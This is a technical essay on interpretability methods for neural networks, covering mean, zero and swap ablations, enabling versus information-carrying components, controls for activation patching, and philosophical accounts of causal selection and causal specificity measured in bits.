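The division of a component into a mean and a varying part also applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, do this for small changes. Let $z$ be the feature's activation, and let $g$ be the model's sensitivity, the amount by which the right answer's log-probability rises per unit of $z$. To a first approximation, zeroing the feature changes that log-probability by

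$$-\mathbb{E}[zg] = -\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[g] \;-\; \mathrm{Cov}(z, g).$$

(They sum this over all positions in the text.) Setting the feature to its mean instead changes the activation by $\mathbb{E}[z] - z$. The same calculation then gives $-\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)$ alone, because keeping the mean removes the first term.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others, and the model's sensitivity to it, $g$, is 0.3 where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere. The total effect of zeroing the feature is −0.3. The average activation is 1 and the average sensitivity is 0.03, so the mean term is −0.03 and the covariance term is −0.27. Nine tenths of the effect therefore comes from the feature being active on the same prompts where the model is sensitive to it.

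Guo and colleagues tested features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model. The covariance term was larger than the mean term for a substantial share of the features they selected. Their predictions from sensitivities had the right sign for 91% to 97% of single-feature ablations that had any effect, so the approximation works reasonably well at this scale.

The mean term and the covariance do not separate enabling effects from information. Guo and colleagues calculate both within groups of prompts that have the same task, answer and length. A feature that is always on when the answer is "Turkish" and off for every other language would be constant within its group, so its whole effect would fall under the mean term, even if the model used the feature to choose the answer. The covariance can also miss information because it describes an average effect, in which increases on some prompts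 can cancel decreases on others.

### A mean that the model never produces

The average of a component's values may be a value that it never takes. Suppose the unit in the first toy example read the size of $c$ and ignored its sign:

$$h = \max(0,\ s + |c| - 3),$$

with $c$ equal to 3 on half of the inputs and −3 on the other half. The sign has no effect on $h$, so the network is always right. The mean of $c$ is 0, which makes mean ablation identical to zero ablation, and both reduce accuracy to 50%. Fixing $c$ at 3 or at −3 gives 100%. An experimenter who tried only the mean would conclude that the network uses the variation in $c$, when it only needs $c$ to be large.

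Replacing a component's output with its average can cause a similar problem. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a length of 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a length of about 0.71. When the outputs point in many directions, their average is much shorter than any of them, so normalization enlarges everything else in the stream.

For sparse features, zero may be a more natural constant than the mean. A feature that is zero on 99% of tokens and 10 on the rest has a mean of 0.1, a value it never takes.

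According to Li and Janson, no constant does better than the mean if the model's output is a linear function of the component's output, with coefficients unrelated to the component's value, and the loss is the squared distance between the model's outputs before and after the replacement. Most of a transformer is far from linear, so researchers have to check how useful the mean is for each component.

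Training the network with dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of it, could instead make zero a neutral value, because later layers would learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that this changes the model under study. Dropout also tends to spread each computation over several parts so that no single part is essential, which makes the computation harder to locate.

### Narrow sets of prompts

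A narrow reference distribution can make a signal look constant, as with the repeated name in the Mary-and-John task. The same can happen to a signal that identifies the task itself. Suppose a component has an overall mean of $m$ across many tasks and a mean of $m_t$ on task $t$. Its output on an input from that task is

$$A(x) = m + (m_t - m) + d_t(x).$$

The middle term identifies the task. It varies across a mixture of tasks, and the model may use it to decide what to do. If every test prompt comes from one task, the term is constant, and replacing the component's output with $m_t$ preserves it.

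Searching for the optimal constant doesn't solve this, because the search can select a value that signals the task. The result is valid for a claim about that task alone, but it doesn't show that the component only keeps later layers in a useful range. Repeating the test on a mixture of tasks, with one constant for all of them, would distinguish that role from signaling the task.

The grammar experiments have a related problem because Kryvosheieva and colleagues averaged the component's output over grammatical sentences only. The replacement may therefore itself signal that the sentence is grammatical. If so, the model receives that signal for both sentences in a pair.

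Mean ablation can also leak information through position. In their single-component tests, Li and Janson used a separate constant at each position in the prompt. Prompts vary in length, so if only one reaches a certain position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and ablation removes no information at that position. They avoided this by pooling the later positions, and in the circuit experiments they used one constant for every position after the first.

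### Redundant parts and compensation

Even with a well-chosen constant and a broad set of inputs, a component can carry information that the test misses, because another component supplies it too. Suppose a network has two copies of the signal $s$ from the toy example, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the unit computes

$$h = \max(s_1, s_2),$$

answering yes when $h$ is above 1. If the experimenter fixes $s_1$ at its mean of 1, $h$ is 1 or 2 depending on $s_2$, and every answer is still right. The same is true if only $s_2$ is fixed. Fixing both leaves $h$ at 1 and reduces accuracy to 50%. Either copy looks dispensable by itself, although together they carry all of the information.

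Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name when the heads that usually do so are knocked out. To catch such cases, an experimenter has to replace the outputs of several components with constants at once. This doesn't help if the analysis assumes that the components' effects add up. Bair and colleagues zero random groups of heads and estimate each head's importance with a model that adds the effects of single heads and treats interactions as noise. That worked well for finding arithmetic heads, but the assumption fails for two heads that back each other up, since neither matters until the other is gone.

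Later layers can also seem to compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is present before the ablation. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the difference between the scores for "true" and "false".

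They then varied how much of the signal they removed. Let $a$ be a neuron's value on a statement and $a'$ its value on the partner statement. Setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

The dose is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value on the partner statement, and 0 midway between the two, where the neuron favors neither answer.

On this scale, zero ablation can be very far from a dose of 0, which would remove the signal. If a neuron is at 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, setting it to 0 gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which is four times as strong a signal for "false" as the false statement produces. On the false statement the dose is +4, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal. Setting the neuron to a mean of 4 gives a dose of 0 on both statements. But if its values for another pair are 4.6 and 4.2, the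 same mean gives doses of −2 and +2. With either method, the dose varies from pair to pair and the experimenter can't choose it.

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the right answer at each dose. They tested 81 directions, mostly in later layers, that the neurons could affect. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of 68 of them followed a sloping line:

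$$E(\lambda) = \text{baseline} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. For 52 of the 68 directions, $\gamma$ was negative, so the direction pushes against the neurons' signal in proportion to its strength. The paper calls these directions counterweights.

If a neuron adds 4 to the right answer's margin and a counterweight that depends on the neuron subtracts 1, the net effect is 3. Fixing the neuron at a neutral value removes both effects, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 4. The counterweight has only stopped subtracting 1, but it looks as if it repaired 1 point of the damage. If the counterweight subtracted 4, fixing the neuron would leave the margin unchanged, even though the neuron carries a strong signal that later parts of the network use.

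This account covers one true-or-false task, with the answer read at one token. The researchers chose most of the directions because their output weights favored or suppressed words about truth. A straight line over this range is good evidence against components that switch on suddenly once the signal disappears, but it doesn't rule them out elsewhere. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights, but the other three may work differently.

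### What a harmless constant establishes

If replacing a component's output with a constant does no damage while everything else is left intact, the model didn't need that output to vary across the inputs tested. The component may still have carried plenty of information, like the unused copy $e$ in the first section.

Li and Janson found a large-scale example in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They replaced the output of every attention block after a chosen layer with a fixed vector at the last token, so that no more information could reach that token from the rest of the text. When the chosen layer was about 35 or later, this changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.01. The late attention blocks still take in information from the text, and their outputs presumably vary with it, but the next-token prediction hardly depends on that variation.

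The average loss can also be near zero when a component carries a rare but important signal. If a component reacts to a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a thousand, a constant meaning "no trigger" is right for the other 999. Even if the loss on the remaining prompt is 5, the average is only 0.005. Searches for hidden behavior are meant to find this kind of signal, so the largest losses are worth checking as well as the average.

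If no single constant can replace a component's output, a small set of constants may work. Li and Janson suggest training $k$ constants and using whichever gives the lowest loss on each input. If two constants are enough where one fails, the component may act as a simple switch. In the toy example, $c$ needs one constant, while $s$ needs two, 0 and 2. Because the constant is chosen for each input, the replacement is no longer input-independent, and the choice can supply up to $\log_2 k$ bits of information. If $k$ constants work, $\log_2 k$ bits is therefore a rough upper limit on the information the component must transmit for the behavior.

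## Swapping a component's output between inputs

Fixing a component's output at a constant shows whether a behavior needs that output to vary. Replacing it with the output the component produced on a different input can also show what the variation does. The input that supplies the output is the donor, and the input the model is answering is the recipient. If the component carries the content that decides the answer, the recipient's answer should move toward the one the donor's content implies, as it did in the first toy example.

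The specific wrong answer that a hypothesis predicts is better evidence than a drop in performance, because almost any disturbance can lower a model's performance but few will produce that answer. Many experiments measure only the drop in performance, and its meaning then depends heavily on which input the swapped-in output came from.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that swaps can run in two directions. Putting an output from a normal run into a run on an altered prompt tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behavior, and the reverse swap tests whether the normal output was necessary. The results can differ if, for example, two components each supply the name "Mary", since restoring either one may be sufficient while corrupting only one may do nothing.

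### Four combinations of harm

The two tests, zeroing a component's output and swapping it between inputs, have four possible combinations of results. Each cell of the table lists the simplest interpretation first, then other possible causes.

| | Swapping does little harm | Swapping does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing does little harm | The behavior doesn't use the component. Or another component supplies the same signal, or the donors share it. | The component carries a signal whose absence the model tolerates. Or zeroing also deletes something that worked against the answer, or the swap puts later layers in an unnatural state. |
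| Zeroing does harm | The component is enabling. Or it carries something that donor and recipient share. | The component is carrying. Or it mainly supplies a constant, and the harm from the swap comes from an unnatural state. |

Registers in vision models are a clear case of harm from zeroing without harm from swapping. The earlier experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues fixed registers at their means and tested only image classification. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, added two tasks that depend on the details of an image. One is segmentation, which labels each patch with the object it shows, and the other is matching patches between two images. They also swapped registers between images, choosing donors separately at every layer. These are the results for the smaller of two DINOv3 models from Meta:

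| Registers | Classification | Segmentation | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.0% | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| Set to zero | 25.4% | 47.6% | 57.8% |
| Set to mean | 62.1% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| From other images | 62.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The classification test has 1,000 classes, so a donor image rarely shows the same kind of object, and shared content can't explain the result. Replacing the token that summarizes the image with its mean value reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, so the method detects a component that carries information. Parodi and colleagues could read an image's class from individual registers, but the tasks didn't depend on that information. They trained only simple classifiers on the models' outputs, and a model fine-tuned for a task might use its registers differently.

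When neither intervention does harm, a backup component may be compensating. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well removing one head at a time identifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, zeroing a head's output scored 0.60, replacing it with its mean scored 0.75, and replacing it with outputs from other prompts scored 0.69. Ablating heads in combination scored at least 0.94 with every kind of replacement.

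Swapping can also do more harm than zeroing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simple model, that the two effects depend on different quantities and that the size of one doesn't limit the size of the other. Suppose two components each add −0.5 to a margin whose sign decides the answer. Zeroing one leaves the margin at −0.5, so the answer stays the same. If that component adds +1 on the donor input, swapping in its donor output makes the margin +0.5 and reverses the answer.

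Zeroing can also look mild because it removes any effect a component had against the original prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports an experiment that kept a proposed circuit and replaced the outputs of all other components. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were the components' outputs on another input. Some of the replaced components had been making the prediction less likely.

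### Measuring both effects in GPT-2

Guo and colleagues, whose "Yahoo" example appeared in the first section, quantified the comparison. They treated GPT-2 small as 24 blocks, one attention and one feed-forward in each of 12 layers, and intervened on one block at a time at the last token of the prompt. Their output measure $Y$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one.

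For each prompt, they drew a donor from the ten prompts most similar to it in $Y$ and in how strongly each layer contributed directly to the scores. The aim was to keep the replacement typical for the model while its content changed. They then computed two indices,

$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{\text{zero}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\text{zero}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

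and their difference, $\delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}$. A positive $\delta$ means that the wrong content does more harm than no content.

The denominator gives the index a natural limit of 1. If a swap replaced the whole prompt with an unrelated one, $Y_{\text{swap}}$ would be an independent draw from the same distribution, so the average squared difference would be $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ and the index would be 1. Guo and colleagues treat an index above 1 as a warning that the intervention has pushed the model into an unnatural state, and they don't interpret those blocks. This applied to 3 of the 72 results from three tasks, none of them in factual recall. In one flagged case, a swap moved the correct word from first place to 3,408th. However, an index below 1 doesn't guarantee a natural state.

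On factual recall, three standard scores ranked the first feed-forward block 9th, 11th and 13th of the 24. The scores were the harm from zeroing, the block's direct contribution to the answer and a gradient-based estimate. Swapping ranked the block first, with an index of 0.181, which is 2.31 times the index for zeroing.

Part of the jump in rank may come from how the scores treat increases and decreases. The zero-ablation ranking, at least in a later pruning test, used the average drop in $Y$, so increases on some prompts cancel decreases on others. The two indices square every change, so the ratio of 2.31 doesn't have this problem. Guo and colleagues mention that zeroing ranks this block first in another comparison, presumably by the squared index.

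The pruning test kept the two highest-ranked blocks and zeroed the other 22 at the last token. The model picked the right answer over the wrong one 70.0% of the time with the pair chosen by swapping, compared with 57.4% with the pair chosen by zeroing. The advantage disappeared when more blocks were kept. With four, the ranking from zeroing did slightly better, at 78.0% against 75.4%.

### Finding out what the block carries

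To learn what information the first feed-forward block carries, Guo and colleagues varied what the donor prompt shared with the recipient. Each prompt has a subject, such as a company, and a relation, such as "is owned by". The block's swap index was 0.214 when the donor shared neither, 0.172 when it shared the subject, and 0.081 when it shared the relation. So most of what the block contributes concerns the relation.

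A late attention block showed the opposite pattern. Sharing the subject reduced its index from 0.067 to 0.014, but sharing the relation made little difference. This agrees with earlier research that found late attention retrieves facts about the subject.

The early block may carry information about the prompt's last word rather than the relation. Only one attention block comes before it, so its output at the last token probably depends mostly on that word, such as "by" in "is owned by" or "in" in "can be found in". Prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, so distinguishing the two possibilities would require donor prompts with a different relation but the same last word.

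The results on the Mary-and-John task fit the simpler explanation. Those prompts normally end in "to", so the last word hardly varies. The same block has a $\delta$ of −0.122 on this task, and swapping its output leaves the answer largely intact. Late attention has the largest positive $\delta$, at 0.446. So the block carries information in factual recall but looks more like an enabling component in name completion.

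Guo and colleagues also tried less similar donors for factual recall:

| Donor | Swap index, first feed-forward block |
|---|---|
| Similar prompt | 0.181 |
| Random factual prompt | 0.202 |
| Prompt from the Mary-and-John task | 0.196 |
| Random noise | 0.101 |

Replacing a component's output with noise did over half as much harm as replacing it with a real output from another input, so a good part of the effect doesn't require meaningful content. Real outputs from an unrelated task did as much harm as outputs from similar prompts. The index measures how far the answer moves but not in which direction, so a high value doesn't show that the content swapped in redirected the answer.

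The size of the effect also varies greatly between relations. The index was 0.93 for prompts about ownership, which include the "Yahoo" example, and at most 0.10 for half of the 22 relations.

### What the difference depends on

Guo and colleagues justify $\delta$ with a linear model, which also shows what its sign can and can't establish. Suppose the component's fixed part shifts $Y$ by an amount whose average square is $N$, and its varying part shifts $Y$ with variance $C$. Zeroing removes both parts, for an average squared change of $C + N$. Swapping exchanges one draw of the varying part for another, which gives $2C$. Therefore

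$$\delta = \frac{2C - (C + N)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{C - N}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The sign of $\delta$ shows which part is larger. A component that carries a lot of information still has a negative $\delta$ if its fixed part matters more. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only other model tested, the first attention block has both the largest swap index and a strongly negative $\delta$. Calling such a block enabling would be a mistake, because no constant could replace it.

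The linear model can't fully explain the main result, either. It limits the ratio of the two indices to $2C/(C+N)$, which is at most 2. The observed ratio was 2.31 in GPT-2 and reached 5.37 in the first feed-forward block of the Qwen model. Later layers must respond in a way that makes swapping in an output from another input more harmful than the linear model predicts, or zeroing the output less harmful.

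Since the result depends on zero as the baseline, Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with mean ablation. For GPT-2's first feed-forward block, the swap index was 0.170 and the mean-ablation index 0.103, so the difference was still positive (0.067). But in the linear model, mean ablation gives a squared change of $C$, half that of a swap, so the difference is positive for any component that carries any information. The mean-ablation index is more informative than the sign of the difference because it is the highest of any block. This suggests that the model depends on variation in this block's output, although a constant other than the mean might do less harm.

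These results come from two small models, using only single-token answers and interventions at the last position. A block that carries information about the subject at the subject's own position could look unimportant in these experiments.

### Controls for the donor

If the donor and recipient share the relevant content, a component that carries that content will look constant. For instance, if both have the same answer, swapping the output of the component that supplies the answer changes nothing. One remedy is to use several kinds of donor, each sharing something different with the recipient, as in the comparison of subjects and relations.

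A swap can also transfer more than the quantity being studied. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), swaps from layer 51 onward made the model output the donor's own answer, because by then the stream already contained a nearly finished answer. That result doesn't show that the swapped vector held the intermediate quantity the researchers were looking for. Pairs are more informative when the hypothesis predicts an answer different from both the donor's and the recipient's. In 8 of that paper's 60 pairs, the predicted answer was the same as the donor's.

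In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a swap that restores a behavior must beat two controls. The first uses a donor that follows the same rule with different tokens, so whatever it restores must come from content that doesn't depend on the tokens. The second swaps the same number of random heads at the same positions. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used donors built around a different item. Outputs from the same item restored nearly all of the behavior or more, while those from other items made it worse on average.

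The recipient, meaning the input that receives the swapped output, should also stay fixed. *RouteVerify* (2026), a study of how models judge reasoning steps, swaps outputs between correct and incorrect steps. If the swap only makes the model less decisive, its judgments of the two steps move closer together, which can look as if the swap transferred information about correctness. Testing outputs from a correct step and an incorrect step in the same recipient avoids this problem.

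### Swaps that work by an unusual route

A swap combines a component's real output on one input with the rest of the model's run on another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can produce a state that the model never reaches by itself. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the unusual state activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer.

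Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether swaps change a model's answer by pushing later neurons outside their normal range. They swapped the whole residual-stream vector at one token in four unmodified models with up to 7 billion parameters, and none of the swaps that changed the answer relied heavily on such neurons. To check the test, they planted hidden pathways that were silent on ordinary prompts. The test detected 80% to 94% of the swaps that worked through a pathway with neurons outside their range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The results from the unmodified models are therefore evidence against the first kind of pathway, but provide little evidence against the second.

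Searching for the best direction to swap is riskier. When Liu and Chen trained a direction to change "he" to "she" and vice versa in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. Discarding swaps that land far from normal states does not help, because on this task the misleading successes tended to be closer to normal states than the genuine ones.

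### Four kinds of evidence about an attention head

Quirke separates four properties that researchers often treat as interchangeable. The toy example shows how they differ, with $s$ as the signal and $c$ as the constant:

| Property | Test | Result for $s$ | Result for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the output to zero | Accuracy falls to 50% | Accuracy falls to 50% |
| Readability | Train a probe on the output | Perfect | Chance |
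| Repair | Zero the output, then restore it in the same prompt | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| Transfer | Insert the output from an input with the opposite signal | Answer follows the donor | No change |

Repair can't distinguish the effect of a component's fixed part from that of its varying part, because the component's normal output contains both. But repair can show at which positions the model depends on the component.

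Quirke tested attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The most instructive case is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answering questions such as what time it will be some hours after a given time.

Zeroing a set of five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other type of question was 0.486 nats. Probes on the selected heads in Qwen classified question types with 77% to 91% accuracy. Restoring the leading head at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage (apparently the damage from zeroing that head alone), while restoring it at answer positions repaired only 6%.

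This head seems to read the question and store which operation to perform. To test that, Quirke replaced the head's output on a question about subtracting hours with its output on a question about adding them. The log-probability of the answer to the addition question rose by 1.209, which more than tripled its probability. Without a control, this would have been good evidence that the head carries the operation "add".

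In the control, the donor and recipient prompts required the same operation. If the head carries only the operation, the swap should barely raise the donor's answer, but that answer rose by 1.338. Other candidate answers rose too, including impossible ones and ones in the wrong format, so the swap had moved general information about the donor prompt.

None of the heads that seemed to matter while the model was reading the prompt passed the transfer test. In some cases the swap had almost no effect, and in others a control had as much effect as the swap.

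### What a failed transfer leaves open

Swapping the time-arithmetic head's output between prompts had a large effect. The swap would have changed nothing if the output were the same for every prompt, so the head carries some information about the prompt. There is no good evidence that it carries information about the operation.

A head is a better candidate for an enabling component if swapping its output between inputs doesn't change the model's answers. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one head lowered the log-probability of right answers about dates by 0.453, and restoring its output at prompt positions reversed the whole drop. Swapping that output between a question about which date comes before and one about which comes after changed the log-probability of the donor question's answer by only 0.001. But the paired questions otherwise had the same wording and the same two dates, so a head that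 carries the dates would give the same result. Swapping in outputs from questions with other dates, or a mean output over many kinds of question, would show whether the head's output is constant.

A head could also carry information about the operation even if swapping its output doesn't change which operation the model performs. The recipient prompt still specifies subtraction, and other heads can pick up that information. If several components jointly determine the operation, changing one may not be enough to switch it.

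Quirke ran two positive controls to check that transfers of this kind can work. In the first, Quirke inserted a direction averaged from examples of a comparison task into a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task, and the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same direction never succeeded when the prompt explicitly called for the opposite. The method can supply missing information in Qwen, but this control doesn't show that it can override an instruction.

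The second control used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model stored the operation compactly in the residual stream. Adding the difference between the two operations' average vectors in that run raised the rate of donor-operation answers from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random direction reached 0.33. This showed that an override is possible with a residual-stream direction in a toy model. Neither control tested an attention head in a large model with a competing instruction, so Quirke doesn't treat the failed transfers as proof that the heads lack the operation.

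## Enabling causes and specific causes

Philosophers of science have long argued about a distinction much like the one between enabling and carrying components. A match lights only if someone strikes it and oxygen is present, yet people say that the striking caused the fire and treat the oxygen as a background condition. Philosophers call this choice causal selection, and they disagree about whether it reflects a real difference between causes or only the interests of the person asking.

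### Causes and background conditions

In *A System of Logic*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill says that the cause of an event is the whole "assemblage" of its conditions. On this view, when a match lights, the oxygen is as much a part of the cause as the striking, and Mill saw no scientific reason to single out either.

In his 1974 book on causation, J. L. Mackie agreed that the choice depends on the speaker but described in more detail how speakers make it. Someone asking a causal question takes some setting for granted, which Mackie called the causal field, and wants to know what made the difference within it. Oxygen can't be the answer to a question about matches in ordinary air, because it is part of the setting, but it can be the answer if the question is about matches in sealed jars, some of which contain no air.

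The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed in 1959 that a cause is a departure from the normal course of things. *Causal selection in context* (Farrell, 2025) cites their work for the case of a burning cigarette dropped in a forest. The air is always there and the cigarette isn't, so the cigarette explains the fire. The same rule can pick out oxygen as the cause, and *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) illustrates this with a fire in a factory from which oxygen is normally removed.

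The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* treats Mill and Mackie's view as standard. They hold that there is no objective basis for selecting one condition as the cause. The entry describes Hart and Honoré's view as an occasional challenge to this. How often a factory contains oxygen is a matter of fact, but someone has to decide to compare the day of the fire with other days in that factory rather than with other buildings, where oxygen is always present. "Normal" can also mean what people ought to do, which can't be determined by counting past cases.

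### Actual and potential difference makers

Geneticists usually cite genes as the causes of a trait and treat the rest of the cell as background, although the trait needs both. In *Causes that Make a Difference* (2007), the philosopher of biology C. Kenneth Waters argues that such choices are partly objective. He builds on James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. By that standard, the striking, the oxygen, the gene and the rest of the cell are all causes.

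Waters adds a population, such as the flies in an experiment, and an actual difference within it, such as some flies having red eyes and others not. A potential difference maker is anything that would change eye color if it varied. An actual difference maker also varies in the population, and its variation accounts for at least some of the difference in eye color. In the classic fruit fly experiments, one gene was the only actual difference maker for eye color. Many proteins were also necessary, but every fly had them.

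In the toy network from the first section, where $h = \max(0,\ s + c - 3)$, the signal $s$ is an actual difference maker over the stated inputs, while $c$, which is always 3, is only a potential one. In general, an enabling component is a potential difference maker for the behavior but not an actual one over the reference distribution. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B fit this description fairly well.

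### Dials and switches

When several causes vary at once, some may control the effect more finely than others. Woodward (2010) calls these causes more specific. A highly specific cause has many possible values, and each produces its own value of the effect, or nearly so. (Woodward also uses the term for a cause that has only one effect, when that effect has only one cause.) A radio's tuning dial is specific in the first sense because each position gives a different station. The on/off switch is just as necessary for hearing anything, but it can't select a station.

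DNA is the usual biological example of a dial. Changing its sequence changes the sequence of the RNA that the cell copies from it, in many distinct ways. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that does the copying, is more like a switch. Weber points out in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* that altering the polymerase affects whether and how fast a cell makes a protein, but can't produce a protein with a chosen sequence.

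Developmental biologists make a related distinction between permissive and instructive causes. A single protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part. If the cells already contain what determines the part's form, the protein only permits the growth, and the instructions come from the cells. In *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, Calcott (2017) used a simple model to test Woodward's suggestion that specificity explains this distinction, and concluded that comparing the specificity of two causes isn't enough. Bourrat replied in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* that two measures together are enough, one of how much information the cause provides about the effect and one of how close their relationship is to one-to-one.

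A permissive cause differs slightly from an enabling component. The protein that triggers growth is present in some cases and absent in others, and growth depends on whether it is present. If $c$ in the toy network were sometimes 0, it would be a permissive cause, but it would also be a carrying component rather than an enabling one.

### Measuring specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned Woodward's idea into a number. They measure how much information interventions on a cause $C$ provide about its effect $E$:

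$$I(\hat C; E) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat C).$$

The hat means that an experimenter sets the value of $C$, drawing it from a chosen distribution. The entropy of the effect, $H(E) = -\sum_e p(e)\log_2 p(e)$, measures in bits how uncertain $E$ is across these interventions. $H(E \mid \hat C)$ is the average uncertainty that remains when we know which value the experimenter set.

A radio has a power switch and a dial with eight equally likely positions. If the switch is always on, the dial provides 3 bits about what the radio plays, because $\log_2 8 = 3$, and the switch provides none. If the switch is on half the time, the dial provides 1.5 bits and the switch provides 1 bit. The switch can never provide more than 1 bit because it has only two settings.

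The values must come from interventions. The component $e$ in the first section copied $s$ but didn't feed into anything. An observer who only recorded values would find 1 bit of mutual information between $e$ and the output. If an experimenter sets $e$ at random, the output doesn't respond and the measure is zero. Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, points out more generally that mutual information, even conditional on other variables, need not reflect causal influence.

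*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2008) had already defined a closely related quantity called information flow. It also uses interventions, and it can be calculated while other variables are held at set values. One can therefore measure how much $s$ contributes when $c$ is 3 and, separately, when $c$ is 0.

### The toy network in bits

When $s$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability and $c$ is always 3, $h$ equals $s$. The output has 1 bit of entropy and $s$ fully determines it, so $s$ provides 1 bit of information. Knowing that $c$ is 3 doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the output, so $c$ provides 0 bits.

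Now suppose that the experimenter also sets $c$ to 0 or 3 with equal chance. The output is 2 only when $s$ is 2 and $c$ is 3, which happens a quarter of the time, and is 0 otherwise. Its entropy is 0.811 bits. If $s$ is 0, the output is certainly 0. If $s$ is 2, the output depends on $c$, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Therefore

$$I(\hat s; h) = 0.811 - \tfrac12(0 + 1) = 0.311 \text{ bits}.$$

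The calculation for $c$ is the same with the two letters exchanged, so $c$ also provides 0.311 bits.

Here are the results for some other distributions:

| Values of $s$ | How often $c$ is 3 (otherwise 0) | Bits from $s$ | Bits from $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2, equal chance | Always | 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equal chance | 99.9% | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| 0 or 2, equal chance | 90% | 0.758 | 0.093 |
| 0 or 2, equal chance | 50% | 0.311 | 0.311 |
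| 0 or 2, equal chance | 10% | 0.052 | 0.186 |
| Always 2 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The wiring is the same in every row and treats $s$ and $c$ alike. The unit adds them, so exchanging their values leaves $h$ unchanged. In the first row, they differ only in which values they take. In the last row, their roles are reversed, as the roles of oxygen and a spark would be in a factory where sparks are routine and oxygen is rare.

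The radio is different, because the dial provides more information than the switch even when the switch is on half the time. The radio's wiring and the number of settings also matter. Massive activations may be limited in the same way. If normalization cancels most of the variation in their size, as seems likely in LLaMA2-7B, they have low specificity under any distribution that keeps them large and in proportion.

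A rare change in $c$ does make it an actual difference maker, but hardly a specific one. If $c$ is 3 on 99.9% of inputs and 0 on the rest, it provides an average of a thousandth of a bit about the output. The average is small because the change is rare, as with the average loss from a rare trigger. On the one input in a thousand where $c$ is 0, knowing this provides almost a full bit, since it rules out an output of 2.

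### Who chooses the distribution

Griffiths and colleagues state that the specificity of a cause isn't well defined without a probability distribution over its values. Once the distribution is fixed, the numbers in the table follow from arithmetic and don't depend on anyone's interests, so the dispute is about where the distribution comes from.

Waters anticipated the objection that the choice of population depends on the investigator's interests. Waters replied that this choice only specifies the effect to be explained, and the world then determines its causes. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts most of Waters's argument but rejects this reply. Choosing the experimental flies makes eye color the effect to be explained, but it also determines that the gene may vary and the protein may not. In Woodward's framework, a cause is defined partly by the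 values it may take, so choosing the population also partly selects the cause. Northcott concludes that the asymmetry is partly pragmatic and that Mill's view survives.

Northcott seems right about this, because describing the effect as "the value of $h$" doesn't determine which row of the table applies unless we also specify how $c$ behaves.

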